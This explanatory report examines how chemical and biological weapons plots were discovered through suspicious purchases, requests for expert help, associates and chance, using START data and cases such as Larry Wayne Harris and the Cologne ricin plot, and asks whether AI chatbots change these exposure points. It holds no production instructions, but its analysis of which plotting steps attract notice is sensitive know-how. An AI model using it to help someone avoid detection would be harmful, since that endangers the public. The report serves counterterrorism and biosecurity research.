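# How Chemical and Biological Weapons Plots Were Exposed by Purchases, Requests for Expert Help and Associates, and What AI Changes

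## What is an exposure point in a chemical or biological plot?

Chemical and biological weapons plots are attempts to injure or kill with poison or disease. Governments have run the largest weapons programs, but non-state actors, including cults, insurgents, terrorist cells and people acting alone, have also tried to obtain such weapons. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the databases of such cases that the START consortium keeps at the University of Maryland, and observes that the people in them generally had little chemical or biological skill or experience. People who lack skill or materials have often turned to a seller, a scientist or a friend with a useful job, any of whom may become suspicious and call the police.

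An exposure point is a moment when a plot becomes visible to someone who could report or stop it. A plotter who would once have asked a chemist a question can now ask an AI chatbot instead. Whether that makes plots harder to discover depends on how earlier plots were discovered.

Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, studied unsuccessful attacks against the United States and found that the authorities disrupted most plots after obtaining precise information about a particular plan by a particular group, usually through domestic police and security work. Popular accounts of counterterrorism instead feature an analyst who links faint clues from many places. For the authorities to obtain such precise information, someone must first have seen something.

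An exposure point is a step that could reveal a plot to someone else, whether or not the step is difficult. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) surveyed the illicit use of biological agents over the twentieth century, and in the 2001 revision he concluded that access to agents had never been much of a limit on the people he studied. That conclusion is about difficulty, and even an easy purchase can make a seller suspicious and give them the buyer's name and address. If the plotter carries out a hard step alone, there may be no witness at all.

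### Pathogens, toxins and chemical agents

A pathogen is a living organism or virus that causes disease, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. A toxin is a poison that a living thing makes. Ricin, which comes from castor seeds, is the toxin that appears most often in plots. A chemical agent is a toxic chemical used to injure or kill, such as cyanide or the nerve agent sarin.

Toxins, unlike pathogens, do not multiply, so a toxin acts on its victim much as a chemical does. Treaty law and the main databases still class toxins as biological, which can mislead because plots counted as biological very often involve a poison and no pathogen. About half of the biological events in START's database of ideological plots involved a toxin, according to Binder, as did every one in its smaller database of criminal cases.

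These materials come from different places, so different people may notice when someone acquires them. A pathogen can come from a culture collection (a repository that supplies microbes to researchers), another laboratory, or nature. Carus found 33 cases in which a non-state actor acquired a biological agent, including toxins. Legitimate suppliers were the source in 11 of them and theft in four, and nearly all the thieves already had lawful access to the place they stole from. Few people are in a position to notice such a purchase or theft, but those who are, such as a curator, a supplier's order clerk or a colleague who looks after the freezer, are well informed. US controls now involve officials too. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) explains that the Federal Select Agent Program requires every organization in the country that possesses, uses or transfers certain high-risk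 pathogens and toxins to register. A plotter who collects an organism from nature needs no supplier, so the plot has to be exposed at another stage or by someone who knows the plotter.

In six of Carus's cases the perpetrators made the agent themselves, and each time it was ricin. Ricin comes from castor seed, which is common and has lawful uses. Almost all sales of the seed are innocent, so the suspicious part of a ricin plot is likely to be what the person asks, says or keeps at home.

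Many toxic chemicals are sold for ordinary industrial uses, so a vendor has to judge the customer more than the substance. Some plotters never deal with a vendor. Binder describes a criminal group that released a fumigant in Hawaiian nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017. The group diverted the fumigant from a termite-control company within its own enterprise and stole more from competing firms in burglaries. In that case, the possible witnesses were employees and the burgled firms.

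### The stages of a plot and who can see them

Published descriptions of how a plot proceeds differ in detail. Batalis describes a planning phase, which runs from the first idea through research, and a physical phase of acquiring materials, producing the agent and releasing it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on testing how much AI models help non-experts, lists more steps. It places the choice of agent and target before acquisition, and adds a separate step between production and use for turning the agent into a weapon. Five general stages cover what these descriptions share.

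| Stage | What happens | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A person or group decides to cause harm | Family, friends, fellow members, readers of online posts |
| Learning | The plotter looks for knowledge | Scientists, technicians or militants whom the plotter asks; a company that runs an AI model |
| Obtaining materials | The plotter buys, steals or receives what the plan needs | Sellers, carriers, laboratory custodians, employers |
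| Production | The plotter makes or prepares the agent | Housemates, neighbors, landlords, doctors who treat an accidental poisoning |
| Delivery | The plotter tries to reach the victims | Accomplices, bystanders, doctors, public health investigators |

A plotter's visibility varies most at the learning stage. Someone who reads alone has no witness, and Batalis points out that much of what a chatbot offers was already available in libraries, scientific papers and online guides. A plotter who asks another person creates a witness. Questions to a chatbot may also be noticed if an AI provider (a company that runs the model on its own servers) logs and reviews them. No company can review the questions when people run a model on their own machines.

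Delivering the agent does not always expose a plot. Nearly all the bioterrorists in Carus's survey wanted to keep their use of an agent secret, often because success depended on nobody realizing that the outbreak was deliberate. When members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon in 1984, an estimated 751 people fell ill, and public health investigators at first got the cause wrong.

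The stages do not always come in order. Batalis notes that steps can repeat or change places, and a plot in Sydney in 2017 did both. In Binder's account, a cell directed by an Islamic State controller in Syria planned a chemical attack, then gave it up for a bomb on an aircraft. When the bomb failed, the cell went back to chemicals, and the authorities stopped this last plan before an attack. Each time plotters change plans, they have to seek new knowledge and materials, which exposes them again to people who might notice.

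### Procurement, expert-seeking and associates

Most of what outsiders have noticed falls under procurement, expert-seeking or associates. Procurement means buying, stealing or being given materials or equipment, and it exposes a plot when someone notices the order, the parcel or the missing stock. Expert-seeking means asking a scientist, technician, experienced militant or other knowledgeable person for help, and the request itself exposes the plot. An associate is anyone who knows the plotter personally, including relatives, friends, colleagues and accomplices. Associates learn of plots when they hear a remark, find equipment in a shared kitchen, or are invited to join.

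It helps to sort cases by what the witness noticed rather than by who the witness was. Suppose a buyer orders a substance from an online seller and asks the seller for advice in the same exchange. The order is procurement and the question is expert-seeking, although one person saw both. If the question made the seller uneasy, a plotter with an AI model might never have asked the seller, but if the order did, AI would have changed nothing. The counterfactual test is to ask whether a plot would still have come to light if the plotter had used AI for a given task.

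An accomplice recruited for his training is harder to classify. If he refuses and calls the police, the plotter's request for expert help exposed the plot. If he joins, he becomes an associate, and anything he later lets slip or reports counts as exposure by an associate. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* counts "human resources" as part of acquisition, alongside raw materials and equipment. This is reasonable for testing whether a plan is complete, but it obscures a difference that matters when studying how plots are discovered, because a recruit, unlike equipment, can have second thoughts and talk.

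Theft from a workplace can also be hard to classify. If a colleague notices that cultures are missing from the collection, procurement is the better label, even though he knows the thief personally. If he had instead noticed that the thief was bitter and talked of revenge, the plot would have been exposed through an associate. Some real cases involve both kinds of evidence and belong in both categories.

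Other plots are exposed by chance discovery rather than through a seller, an expert or a friend. Police stop a car or search a house over an unrelated matter and find evidence of the plot.

### From first signal to arrest

Before an arrest in a foiled plot, someone has usually noticed a signal, someone has reported it, and an agency has decided to investigate. News reports tend to credit whoever made the arrest. Accounts that don't separate noticing, reporting and investigating can make a shopkeeper's phone call look like an intelligence success, or the reverse.

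The case of Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas whom the FBI arrested in 2011, has all four in sequence, although his was a bomb plot rather than a chemical or biological one. According to ASIS's *Tripping Up Terrorists* (2012), a scientific supply company tipped off the FBI, which put Aldawsari under surveillance and searched his apartment while he was out. Agents found bomb ingredients, laboratory equipment and a protective suit, and on his computer they found possible targets, including dams and nuclear power plants. The surveillance produced the evidence, but the company had supplied the signal and the report. The material on his computer had not exposed him to anyone before agents searched it.

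A plot can go undetected at any step. For a signal to become a report, the witness has to recognize that something is wrong and know whom to tell. The company in the Aldawsari case knew because of Operation Tripwire, a program the FBI set up in 2003 to have its agents talk to businesses. Many sellers get less help. Batalis reports that experts think life-science providers lack guidance on what counts as concerning or unusual use.

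Police forces have tried to standardize this step. The US suspicious activity reporting scheme gives officers a list of sixteen categories of behavior. *Suspicious preoperational activities and law enforcement interdiction of terrorist plots* (2018) set out to validate that list against past terrorism cases. Such categories catch only some of the clues that matter. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined how US terrorist plots came to light, and the trade outlet ExecutiveGov noted in its summary of the findings that not every clue would have met the standard for a suspicious activity report.

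A report may then lead to no action. Tips about suspects come from family, friends and the public, but Security Magazine's *The Missed Signs of Terrorism* says there are more extremists than police can monitor at once. RAND's summary of *Building on Clues* recommends a quality check to ensure that officers pursue initial clues and share what they find, which suggests that they don't always do so.

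An investigation may not establish what the person intended. Larry Wayne Harris, who had links to white supremacist groups, bought the bacterium that causes plague. He said he wanted it for medical research, and according to Carus, investigators found no evidence of a harmful purpose.

Sometimes the steps happen at once, as when an undercover officer posing as a seller both sees the signal and investigates it. If the police were already watching the buyer, the sham sale did not expose the plot, even if it later features prominently in court.

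A missed signal is an exposure point that someone saw but that led to no effective action. Better reporting and follow-up can help with missed signals, but not with steps that nobody was in a position to see. One plot may also have several exposure points. For example, a seller may hesitate, a chemist may refuse to help, and a sister may worry, but only the sister calls the police. A tally of how plots were discovered will probably count only the sister's call, so such tallies are a poor guide to how many chances there were to expose a plot.

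### Ideological plots and criminal poisonings

Carus uses the word bioterrorism only for acts by people with a political, religious, ecological or other ideological cause. He calls acts motivated by revenge, greed or private hatred biocrimes. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. Police arrested Thomas Lavy, a survivalist in Arkansas, in 1995 for possessing ricin, and he killed himself before anyone established what he wanted it for. Even a famous target does not prove that the motive was ideological. Binder classes four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012 as plainly criminal.

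Criminal cases are useful evidence partly because ideological ones are scarce. Carus could confirm so few that he widened his study to include criminals, who had to obtain, develop and use an agent just as terrorists did and faced the same technical difficulties. START came to a similar view. While collecting data on individual perpetrators, its researchers kept finding poisonings that every existing database left out because they had no ideological motive, although many involved the same agents and had caused, or could have caused, numerous casualties. They built a separate database for these cases. Binder's comparison suggests that the great majority of ideological actors had low technical ability, similar to that of most criminals.

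Carus urged caution in drawing conclusions about terrorists from criminals, and the two differ in ways that affect how plots are exposed. Individuals were responsible for 87 percent of the events in START's criminal database but only 14 percent of those in its ideological one, where formal groups predominate. A lone poisoner has no accomplices to inform on him. Binder also finds relatively frequent insider involvement in the criminal cases, and an insider may not need an outside seller. Criminal cases are therefore better evidence of how an individual's orders and questions can expose him than of how information leaks from groups.

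Researchers get selective information about both kinds of case. START's staff worked only from public sources and interviewed no investigators. The United States accounts for 62 percent of the criminal events, which Binder attributes largely to its accessible court records. Press accounts depend on what officials choose to release, and officials may have good reason to leave out an informant.

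## How have chemical and biological plots usually been discovered?

Many of the discoveries that researchers have been able to classify came from police searches, surveillance or accident, and many other cases have no public explanation of how they were discovered. Purchases, requests for expert help and reports from associates therefore explain only some of the discoveries. It is hard to say how many, because researchers' categories tend to describe what the police did last and leave out who first noticed something.

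### The START event data

Most of the systematic evidence comes from START's database of ideological plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When Binder described it in January 2025, it held 593 events from 65 countries between 1990 and 2024. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, which describes an earlier version, lists failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots" as well as attacks, so some entries concern people who never got much beyond an intention.

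Someone carried out or attempted an attack in 284 of the 593 events. Binder calls the other 309 "non-attacks", in which the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them first. Researchers call it interdiction when the authorities stop a plot, and interdicted plots are the natural place to look for evidence of how plots are discovered.

About 77 percent of the events involved a chemical agent and 22 percent a biological one. These categories overlap because the plotters in 51 events explored both. Only 28 of the attacks or attempts used a biological agent, and every one of those since 2011 used a toxin. General findings about how CBRN plots come to light are therefore mostly about poisons, and are weak evidence of how anyone would catch a person growing a pathogen.

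At least 122 of the attacks in the data, or 43 percent, also took place during an active insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Sri Lanka. Binder notes that insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorist groups. A group that controls territory has little to fear from a suspicious shopkeeper, so lessons from its attacks do not easily apply to a student plotting in a rented apartment.

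Some plotters dropped their plots themselves. START's staff know of 32 such plots, 12 of which (37.5 percent) led to a later plot with conventional weapons. The Sydney cell's was one of these. A simpler example is a couple in Britain who planned a ricin attack in 2016 and then switched to a bomb. Binder thinks it possible that many successful bombers first looked into chemical or biological weapons and gave up the idea, though nobody has demonstrated this.

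In these cases, it is hard to tell what exposed the plot. Police might learn of a couple because of a bomb and find their notes on ricin afterwards. The database would then count the ricin plan as a discovered plot, although nothing about ricin led police to it. If plotters abandon a plan and do nothing else, researchers may never hear of it.

### Searches, surveillance and unknown causes

McCann (2021), in *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, studied interdicted plots, which he said earlier scholars had not examined. He used simple counts and cross-tabulations of data from POICN, the predecessor of START's current database. Successful interdictions often followed a probable-cause search or a surveillance operation, but often the reason for the interdiction was unknown. McCann found that the cases varied widely in how the authorities stopped them, their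 jurisdiction, whether international cooperation had helped, what motivated the plotters, and how the plotters meant to acquire and deliver the weapon. Because of this variation, an average over all the cases may describe few of them well. McCann offered the study as a foundation for later work.

In a probable-cause search, police have reasonable grounds to believe they will find evidence of a crime. The label gives the legal basis for entering a house but not the source of those grounds. A seller may have reported an odd order, a sister may have called the police, or an agency may have been reading the suspect's messages, and a researcher working from a newspaper could correctly record any of these as a probable-cause search. One of the most common categories in the data is therefore also one of the least informative about exposure points.

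Binder gave a conference talk on the subject in October 2024, using START's data up to that year. According to START's summary of the talk, *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, he said that chance encounters with law enforcement had revealed a high proportion of plots, while informants, undercover agents and sting operations had revealed relatively few. He also argued that the figures significantly understate the role of surveillance, especially electronic surveillance by the US government, because many events recorded as probable-cause searches probably began with a tip from surveillance. The summary gives no percentages.

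McCann's and Binder's findings agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because both use data from the same series of databases. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the older database, with 517 events. START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal* describes the current database as its successor, with the same variables and continual updates. If the original staff misread how police found a plot in 1997, both analyses may well contain the mistake.

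The low number of informants does not show how often associates exposed plots. An informant usually passes information to the police over time, often for money or leniency. A mother who phones once about her son is an associate, but few people would call her an informant, and her call might well have led to a search. Sellers and scientists who report a suspicion would not usually be called informants either, and their reports might also have led to searches. Such reports could account for a small share of the probable-cause searches or for most of them.

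Research on terrorism in general has found a larger role for witnesses. *Building on Clues*, by Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, examined US plots of all kinds between 1999 and 2009 and found that observations by law enforcement or the general public led to the discovery of more than 80 percent of the foiled ones. Most of those plots involved guns or explosives. The figure also combines police officers' lucky finds with neighbors' phone calls, which need to be separated here.

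Older and narrower collections do not fill the gap. Carus tallied how people acquired biological agents. His tallies show how often a legitimate supplier had a chance to become suspicious, but not whether any supplier did, or told anyone. Koehler and Popella compiled a dataset of far-right CBRN plots in Western countries and used it to profile the plots and the people behind them. Only two of the 22 right-wing events in START's data reached an attack or an attempt, which suggests why the far right is worth studying separately. The other 20 ended earlier, and case histories are the best way to learn how.

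Based on the published evidence, the three exposure points do not fully explain how plots were discovered. Some were discovered without any seller, expert or associate raising an alarm. Binder's talk suggests that this happened often, but nobody outside government can reliably count the cases.

### Two plots discovered by chance

Myron Tereshchuk, a Maryland businessman, repeatedly threatened a patent-services company against which he had a grievance. He eventually demanded $17 million and told the company to make the check out to him by name. When federal agents searched his home in 2004 over the extortion, they found components for explosives and material connected with ricin. The company had reported the threats to the authorities but had no reason to suspect a toxin.

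William Krar was a Texan with ties to the militia movement. His case began in early 2002, when he mailed forged identity documents to a man in New Jersey and the parcel went to the wrong address. The household that opened it alerted the police. A year later a state trooper in Tennessee stopped Krar's car and found weapons in it. In April 2003 the FBI searched a storage unit he rented in Texas and found a cyanide weapon, machine guns and pipe bombs. Krar pleaded guilty to possessing a chemical weapon. Investigators never publicly identified a target.

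This case counts as a chance discovery. Parcels and carriers usually fall under procurement, but this parcel contained no chemicals or equipment for using them, and the people who reported it were strangers who had received it by mistake. A researcher who began with the search of the storage unit could just as accurately have classified the case as a probable-cause search.

Neither Krar nor Tereshchuk gave away his chemical or toxin activity by seeking knowledge. Even if they had asked a chatbot every technical question, Krar's parcel would still have been misdelivered and Tereshchuk's extortion would still have led agents to him.

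Some plotters are more likely than others to be discovered through this kind of chance. Extortion, forged papers and a car full of weapons each give the police a reason to take an interest in someone. A person who commits no other offense and rarely leaves home is less likely to be discovered this way. The cases exposed by chance may therefore over-represent people who were reckless or already involved in other crimes, and a high proportion of chance discoveries in the past doesn't guarantee that a more careful plotter would be caught the same way.

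### What charging papers reveal and omit

In October 2026 federal prosecutors in Ohio announced that a grand jury had indicted Brandon Baxter, 34, of East Cleveland, on two charges connected with ricin. He is accused of violating the federal prohibitions on biological weapons and of possessing a biological toxin as a "restricted person," a legal category that includes people with serious criminal convictions. Salley (2026), in *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*, reports that the FBI investigated with help from the county sheriff's office and the East Cleveland police, and that Baxter faces up to 15 years in prison. The government still has to prove the charges.

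Salley does not say how anyone came to suspect that Baxter had ricin, and the list of agencies fits several explanations. Local police might have found something during an unrelated call and brought in the FBI, the FBI might have begun the case and asked local officers for help, or a seller or acquaintance might have given a tip. Salley also gives no motive. Baxter had an earlier conviction for terrorism, but that does not establish why he allegedly wanted ricin, so both the motive and the means of discovery should be recorded as unknown for now.

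The omission is normal because a US indictment has to state the offense but not how the investigation started. Affidavits are usually more helpful because an agent who asks a judge for a search or arrest warrant has to give reasons, which often include the first tip. However, a court may seal the affidavit, and the agent may refer to a source without naming them.

Baxter's earlier case was easier to classify. In 2012 he belonged to a group that tried to blow up a bridge south of Cleveland. The affidavit filed with the original charges described a paid FBI informant and an undercover agent who supplied the group with explosives that did not work, so anyone who read it could classify the plot as a sting within days of the arrests. Press reports on the later charge, which involves the same FBI field office, do not give enough information to classify it.

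Early official accounts can also be wrong. National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) discusses a man named Chamberlain, whom the authorities arrested over abrin, a plant toxin similar to ricin, before he had settled on a specific plot. His motive remains unclear. Prosecutors made a claim about how many lethal doses the FBI had recovered from his apartment, but the judge later found that they had never had any reliable basis for it. A researcher who coded the case from the first press reports would have overstated how far it had gone. Coding a case too early can also lead to errors about how it was discovered.

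### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Databases such as START's can include only plots that became public through an attack, an arrest, a confession or some later disclosure. The missing plots probably differ from the recorded ones, since people who bought little, asked nobody for help and told nobody about their plans are the most likely to go undiscovered.

For plots that governments know about, secrecy distorts both the count and the explanations of how they were discovered. Surveillance may have led to some discoveries attributed to chance or to probable-cause searches, because police who have received a secret tip can find a traffic offense and stop the car for that. Outsiders cannot distinguish such a stop from a chance one, which somewhat weakens Binder's finding about chance encounters, though it is still the best available.

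Geography also distorts the data. The United States accounts for 21 percent of START's ideological events and 35 percent of the individuals in its separate database of perpetrators. Binder attributes the 35 percent figure and the American share of criminal cases mainly to open court records. Figures derived from his country totals show that countries also differ sharply in how many of their recorded events stopped short of an attack.

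| Country | All recorded events | Attacks or attempts | Non-attacks | Non-attacks as a share of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 125 | 49 | 76 | 61% |
| Iraq | 52 | 42 | 10 | 19% |
| Russia | 50 | 13 | 37 | 74% |
| Japan | 40 | 27 | 13 | 33% |
| Afghanistan | 25 | 19 | 6 | 24% |

The last column depends partly on which events become public, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of police success. A chlorine bomb in an Iraqi market makes the news, but a plot that soldiers broke up in the same city may never lead to a trial or a press release. In the United States, a foiled plot usually produces a court file. A single official decision can also change the numbers greatly. China's government reported 22 events by one group in 1998, and START has only two other events for China over the whole period.

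Similar doubts apply to comparisons between ideologies. All 22 of the anti-abortion events in the database are attacks or attempts, compared with 70 of the 199 Islamist ones. Anti-abortion attackers may have needed so little preparation that there was nothing to notice beforehand, or police may have stopped a few plots that appear only in local court records. Islamist plots received intense official attention after 2001, and a vague conversation about poison was more likely to lead to an arrest and news coverage.

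Police effort also varies from year to year. The number of non-attacks rose fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005, dropped sharply, then recovered in 2008 to 2012 and again in 2015 to 2020. Binder observes that these surges and declines seem to coincide with stronger enforcement. If so, a rise in discovered plots can mean more people are plotting, more officers are looking, or both. Recent years are especially uncertain because plots can take a long time to become public. START's researchers have had to go back as far as January 2000 to add cases that they had missed or that had only just become public.

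Writers also bias the picture of how plots are discovered by retelling the most memorable cases. According to START's data portal, its researchers built their databases partly because most discussion of CBRN terrorism rested on a few high-profile events. Writers likewise remember the extortionist who asked for a check in his own name and the parcel that went to the wrong house because those stories are odd. They are less likely to retell an order clerk's routine report to the FBI, even if such reports are common. The two accidents show that chance can expose a plot, but not how often it does.

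### Why shares of discoveries are not detection rates

A perfect list of discovered plots, recording how each was really discovered, would show the share exposed by sellers or by scientists, but not the detection rate, which is the probability that a seller or scientist exposes a plot given the chance.

In an invented example, 100 plotters can each be exposed in only one way. Eighty order materials from a seller, and one in eight sellers reports the order. The other 20 ask a scientist for help, and half of the scientists report the request.

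| Exposure point | Plots | Detection rate | Discovered plots | Share of discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from a seller | 80 | 12.5% | 10 | 50% |
| Question to a scientist | 20 | 50% | 10 | 50% |

A researcher who sees only the 20 discovered plots would conclude that sellers and scientists matter equally. For an individual plotter, though, asking a scientist was four times as dangerous as placing an order. The tally hides this because each route's contribution is the number of plots that take it multiplied by its detection rate:

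share from sellers = (plots with an order × sellers' detection rate) ÷ all discovered plots

Different combinations of plot numbers and detection rates can produce the same number of exposed plots. Suppose instead that 800 plotters placed orders and only one seller in 80 made a report. Sellers would still expose ten plots and scientists another ten, so the researcher's list would look the same. But the sellers' detection rate would be 1.25 percent instead of 12.5 percent, and there would be 800 undiscovered plots instead of 80.

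The distinction affects any estimate of what AI might change. If the 20 plotters who would have asked a scientist consult a chatbot instead, and nothing else gives them away, the number of discovered plots falls from 20 to 10 in both versions of the example. The share of plots discovered falls from 20 percent to 10 percent in the first version, but only from about 2.4 percent to 1.2 percent in the second, because almost every plotter there already went undetected.

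## When did an order for materials give a plot away?

Anyone who orders materials gives at least one other person a name, an address and a description of what they want. But in the best-documented cases, the material alone rarely aroused suspicion. A culture collection sent plague bacteria to a man in Ohio and became suspicious only when he telephoned to ask where his order was. Other plots were noticed by a businessman whose company's name the buyers had used, or by an FBI agent posing as the seller.

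### Larry Wayne Harris and the plague bacteria

In May 1995 Harris, who worked at a food-testing laboratory in Lancaster, Ohio, ordered the bacterium that causes plague from the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland. The Washington Post's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* calls the collection the world's largest repository of microorganisms. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *FBI arrest two in Henderson*, Harris used his employer's state laboratory permit to have the bacteria delivered to his house. The collection therefore thought it was dealing with a laboratory and accepted the order.

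A few days later Harris telephoned to ask about the shipment. The employee who took the call became suspicious and told the authorities, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Renegade microbiologists worry federal agents*. Harris might have succeeded if he had not called. The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*, written at the time of the arrest, also traces the alert to a telephone operator at the collection. The employee was probably reacting more to the caller than to the question, since a real laboratory might well ask where its culture was.

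The bacteria reached Harris's home despite the report, and federal agents arrived the next day. About twenty officers and firefighters took part in the raid, according to Carus, and they found the vials in the glove compartment of Harris's car. They also found hand grenade triggers, homemade explosive devices and fuses. The bacteria were freeze-dried, and an Ohio public health spokesman thought the immediate danger to the public was probably minimal.

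It was never clear what Harris wanted the bacteria for, since someone who feared a plague attack might have ordered the same vials as someone planning one. He had lied to get them, he kept explosives, and a document in his house identified him as a lieutenant in the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. But he also had a laboratory job, and he said he was researching a book on how ordinary people could defend themselves against germ warfare. He later published one.

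This uncertainty was decisive because, under the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, prosecutors had to prove that someone held a biological agent for use as a weapon. Simply having plague bacteria was legal. *PLA_gue Germ Terrorism* (1995), a mailing-list summary of a *Washington Post* article, describes the prosecutors' amazement when they discovered this. Ohio first charged Harris with receiving stolen property. Federal prosecutors then charged him with fraud because he had obtained the bacteria by deception.

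In November 1995 Harris accepted a plea bargain that would have limited his sentence to six months in jail, but the judge rejected it. Carus writes that Harris then stood trial, but The Washington Post and The Cincinnati Enquirer report that he pleaded guilty in April 1997 to one count of wire fraud and that prosecutors dropped the other counts. The judge gave him 18 months' probation and 200 hours of community service, and barred him from obtaining bacteria except through verified work at an approved laboratory. He also had to stop claiming that he had worked for the CIA.

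In February 1998 the FBI arrested Harris again, in Nevada, after an informant reported that he and William Leavitt claimed to have "military grade" anthrax. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *FBI cracks anthrax case with informant tip*, the FBI's affidavit stated that in the previous summer Harris had disclosed plans to attack the New York subway with plague, which seemed to supply the missing evidence of intent. Laboratory tests identified the material as a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, and the Justice Department (1998) moved to dismiss the charges four days after the arrests. Carus adds that the informant had two convictions for extortion and had recently fallen out with Leavitt over a business deal. A judge extended Harris's probation by five months because he had broken its terms. Neither case produced a finding that he meant to infect anyone.

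### How the case changed US law

Congress responded to the gap in the law before Harris's court case was over. According to the official history in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, Congress passed Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act because of his mail order. The act became law on April 24, 1996, and Section 511 gave the government 60 days to propose new controls on transfers of dangerous agents and 120 days to complete them. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its proposal, *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Infectious Agents* (1996), on June 10. It issued the final rule on October 24, about two months late.

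The rule applied to facilities that sent or received agents on an official list. *Clinical specimens exempt from CDC regs*, a medical newsletter's report, lists three aims of the proposal: to record where transfers took place, to track who acquired the listed agents, and to set up a way to alert the authorities to unauthorized attempts to obtain them. The third aim bears most directly on the Harris case, because his order came to light only when one employee trusted their own judgment and found someone to tell. Under the new system, an unauthorized attempt to obtain a listed agent was reportable however the customer sounded on the telephone.

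These controls covered transfers, so they did little about people who already had an agent. *Regulation of Select Agents and Toxins in the U.S.* (Bane, 2015) describes how the rules changed after letters containing anthrax, mailed in October 2001, killed five people and made others ill. Congress extended the controls to possession through the Patriot Act that year and the Bioterrorism Act in 2002. A 2012 rule divided the list into tiers and required specific physical and computer security for the most dangerous agents.

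Since then, holding a listed agent without registration has been an offense, even if nobody can show what the agent was for, so prosecutors have not needed to find a false statement on the order form.

### The callers from Canada

Eleven years before Harris, two men deceived the same collection. Carus reconstructs the case mainly from press reports. In September 1984, someone claiming to be Thomas Plaxton, a vice president of a Canadian firm called ICM Sciences, ordered the bacterium that causes tetanus. The collection sent it to a courier's office in a suburb of Buffalo, New York, where a man picked it up.

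ICM Sciences was a real company that supplied biological cultures, but it had not placed the order. Its owner, Serge Julien, learned of the purchase when the courier sent the firm a copy of the shipping invoice. He contacted the collection, which gave him the letter sent with the order. When he saw that the letterhead was fake, he went to the police, and the FBI was also alerted.

About a month after the first order, "Plaxton" ordered again, this time also requesting the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. The FBI had the bacterium replaced with a harmless substance, and on November 21 agents arrested the two men who came to collect the shipment.

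The two men were Kevin Birch, a marketing supervisor at a telephone company, and James Cahoon, who assessed loan applications for a public development corporation in Ontario. Cahoon had reportedly handled an application from ICM Sciences, which would explain how the men knew of the firm. When they were arrested, an FBI agent said the shipment could have been used to make enough bacteria "to wipe out a whole city." Within about a week, the FBI had ruled out terrorism and said the men were acting for personal gain. Press accounts suggested they wanted to kill a racehorse, perhaps for the insurance, and a federal prosecutor later confirmed to Carus that the intended victim was a horse.

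Birch and Cahoon pleaded guilty to fraud by telephone and to conspiracy, and each paid a fine of $1,000. As in Harris's case, prosecutors relied on how the men had obtained the bacteria. The gap in the law that astonished prosecutors in 1995 had therefore been visible for a decade, but Congress had not been prompted to close it by the earlier plot, which targeted a horse.

The collection had noticed nothing wrong with the first order, and the buyers received it. Julien, whose name they had stolen, raised the alarm, rather than the seller or an acquaintance. He was unusually well placed to understand the invoice because his own business supplied cultures.

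### Edward Bachner and the puffer-fish toxin

Federal authorities accused Edward Bachner, who lived in a suburb of Chicago, of posing as a doctor to buy tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison found in puffer fish. FBI agents arrested him in mid-2008 after he accepted a package of it. Claims Journal (2009) reported that his home contained syringes, needles and a book on how to poison people.

The agents knew about the package before Bachner collected it, so someone had already told them about the order. The supplier is by far the most likely source, and summaries of the case credit it with the report. The charges, plea and sentence concern what Bachner did and do not depend on who alerted the FBI, so the supplier's role is less well documented than the culture collection's in the Harris case.

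If the supplier did report him, it may have done so only after a later order. WBEZ's *Man Charged with Puffer Fish Toxin Possession* reports that he faced five counts of acquiring the toxin and five of possessing it, and that agents said they had found empty vials. This suggests that earlier packages had reached him, as Birch and Cahoon's first order had reached them.

In 2009 the government accused Bachner of planning to kill his wife and collect $20 million in life insurance. But in 2011 he pleaded guilty to possessing the toxin with intent to use it as a weapon, wire fraud and making a false tax claim, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Lake in the Hills Man Pleads Guilty to Federal Charges* (2011). Claims Journal (2012) reports that the judge sentenced him to 92 months in prison. Bachner admitted that he meant to use the toxin as a weapon, which the prosecutors of Harris had been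 unable to establish in their case. It is less clear whom he meant to use it on. The South China Morning Post reports that his wife came to court to support him and wrote to the judge that she looked forward to their future together.

### The Cologne ricin plot

Bachner and Harris both wanted something that few people buy. Sief Allah H., a Tunisian living in Cologne, instead ordered castor seeds, which gardeners also buy, from an online shop in May 2018. When police raided his apartment on June 12, they found ricin he had already made.

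Accounts differ on what first drew attention to him. Federal prosecutors said the security services became suspicious after he ordered seeds and equipment online, according to DW's *Man charged with making biological weapon in Cologne* (2018). Police Chief Magazine's *The Rising Threat of Bioterrorism* reports instead that investigators already had intelligence that he had links to Islamic State and had spoken of an attack when they discovered what he had bought. German press reports at the time said a foreign intelligence service had noticed the purchases and alerted Germany.

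These accounts can be reconciled. A foreign service might have been watching Islamic State's online contacts, seen that one of them was buying castor seeds, and told the Germans both facts at once. But the difference matters for the counterfactual test. If the order was noticed first, it exposed the plot. If the intelligence on H.'s contacts came first, those contacts exposed him, and investigators learned from the purchase only what kind of attack to expect. In both versions, the shop played no part in the discovery.

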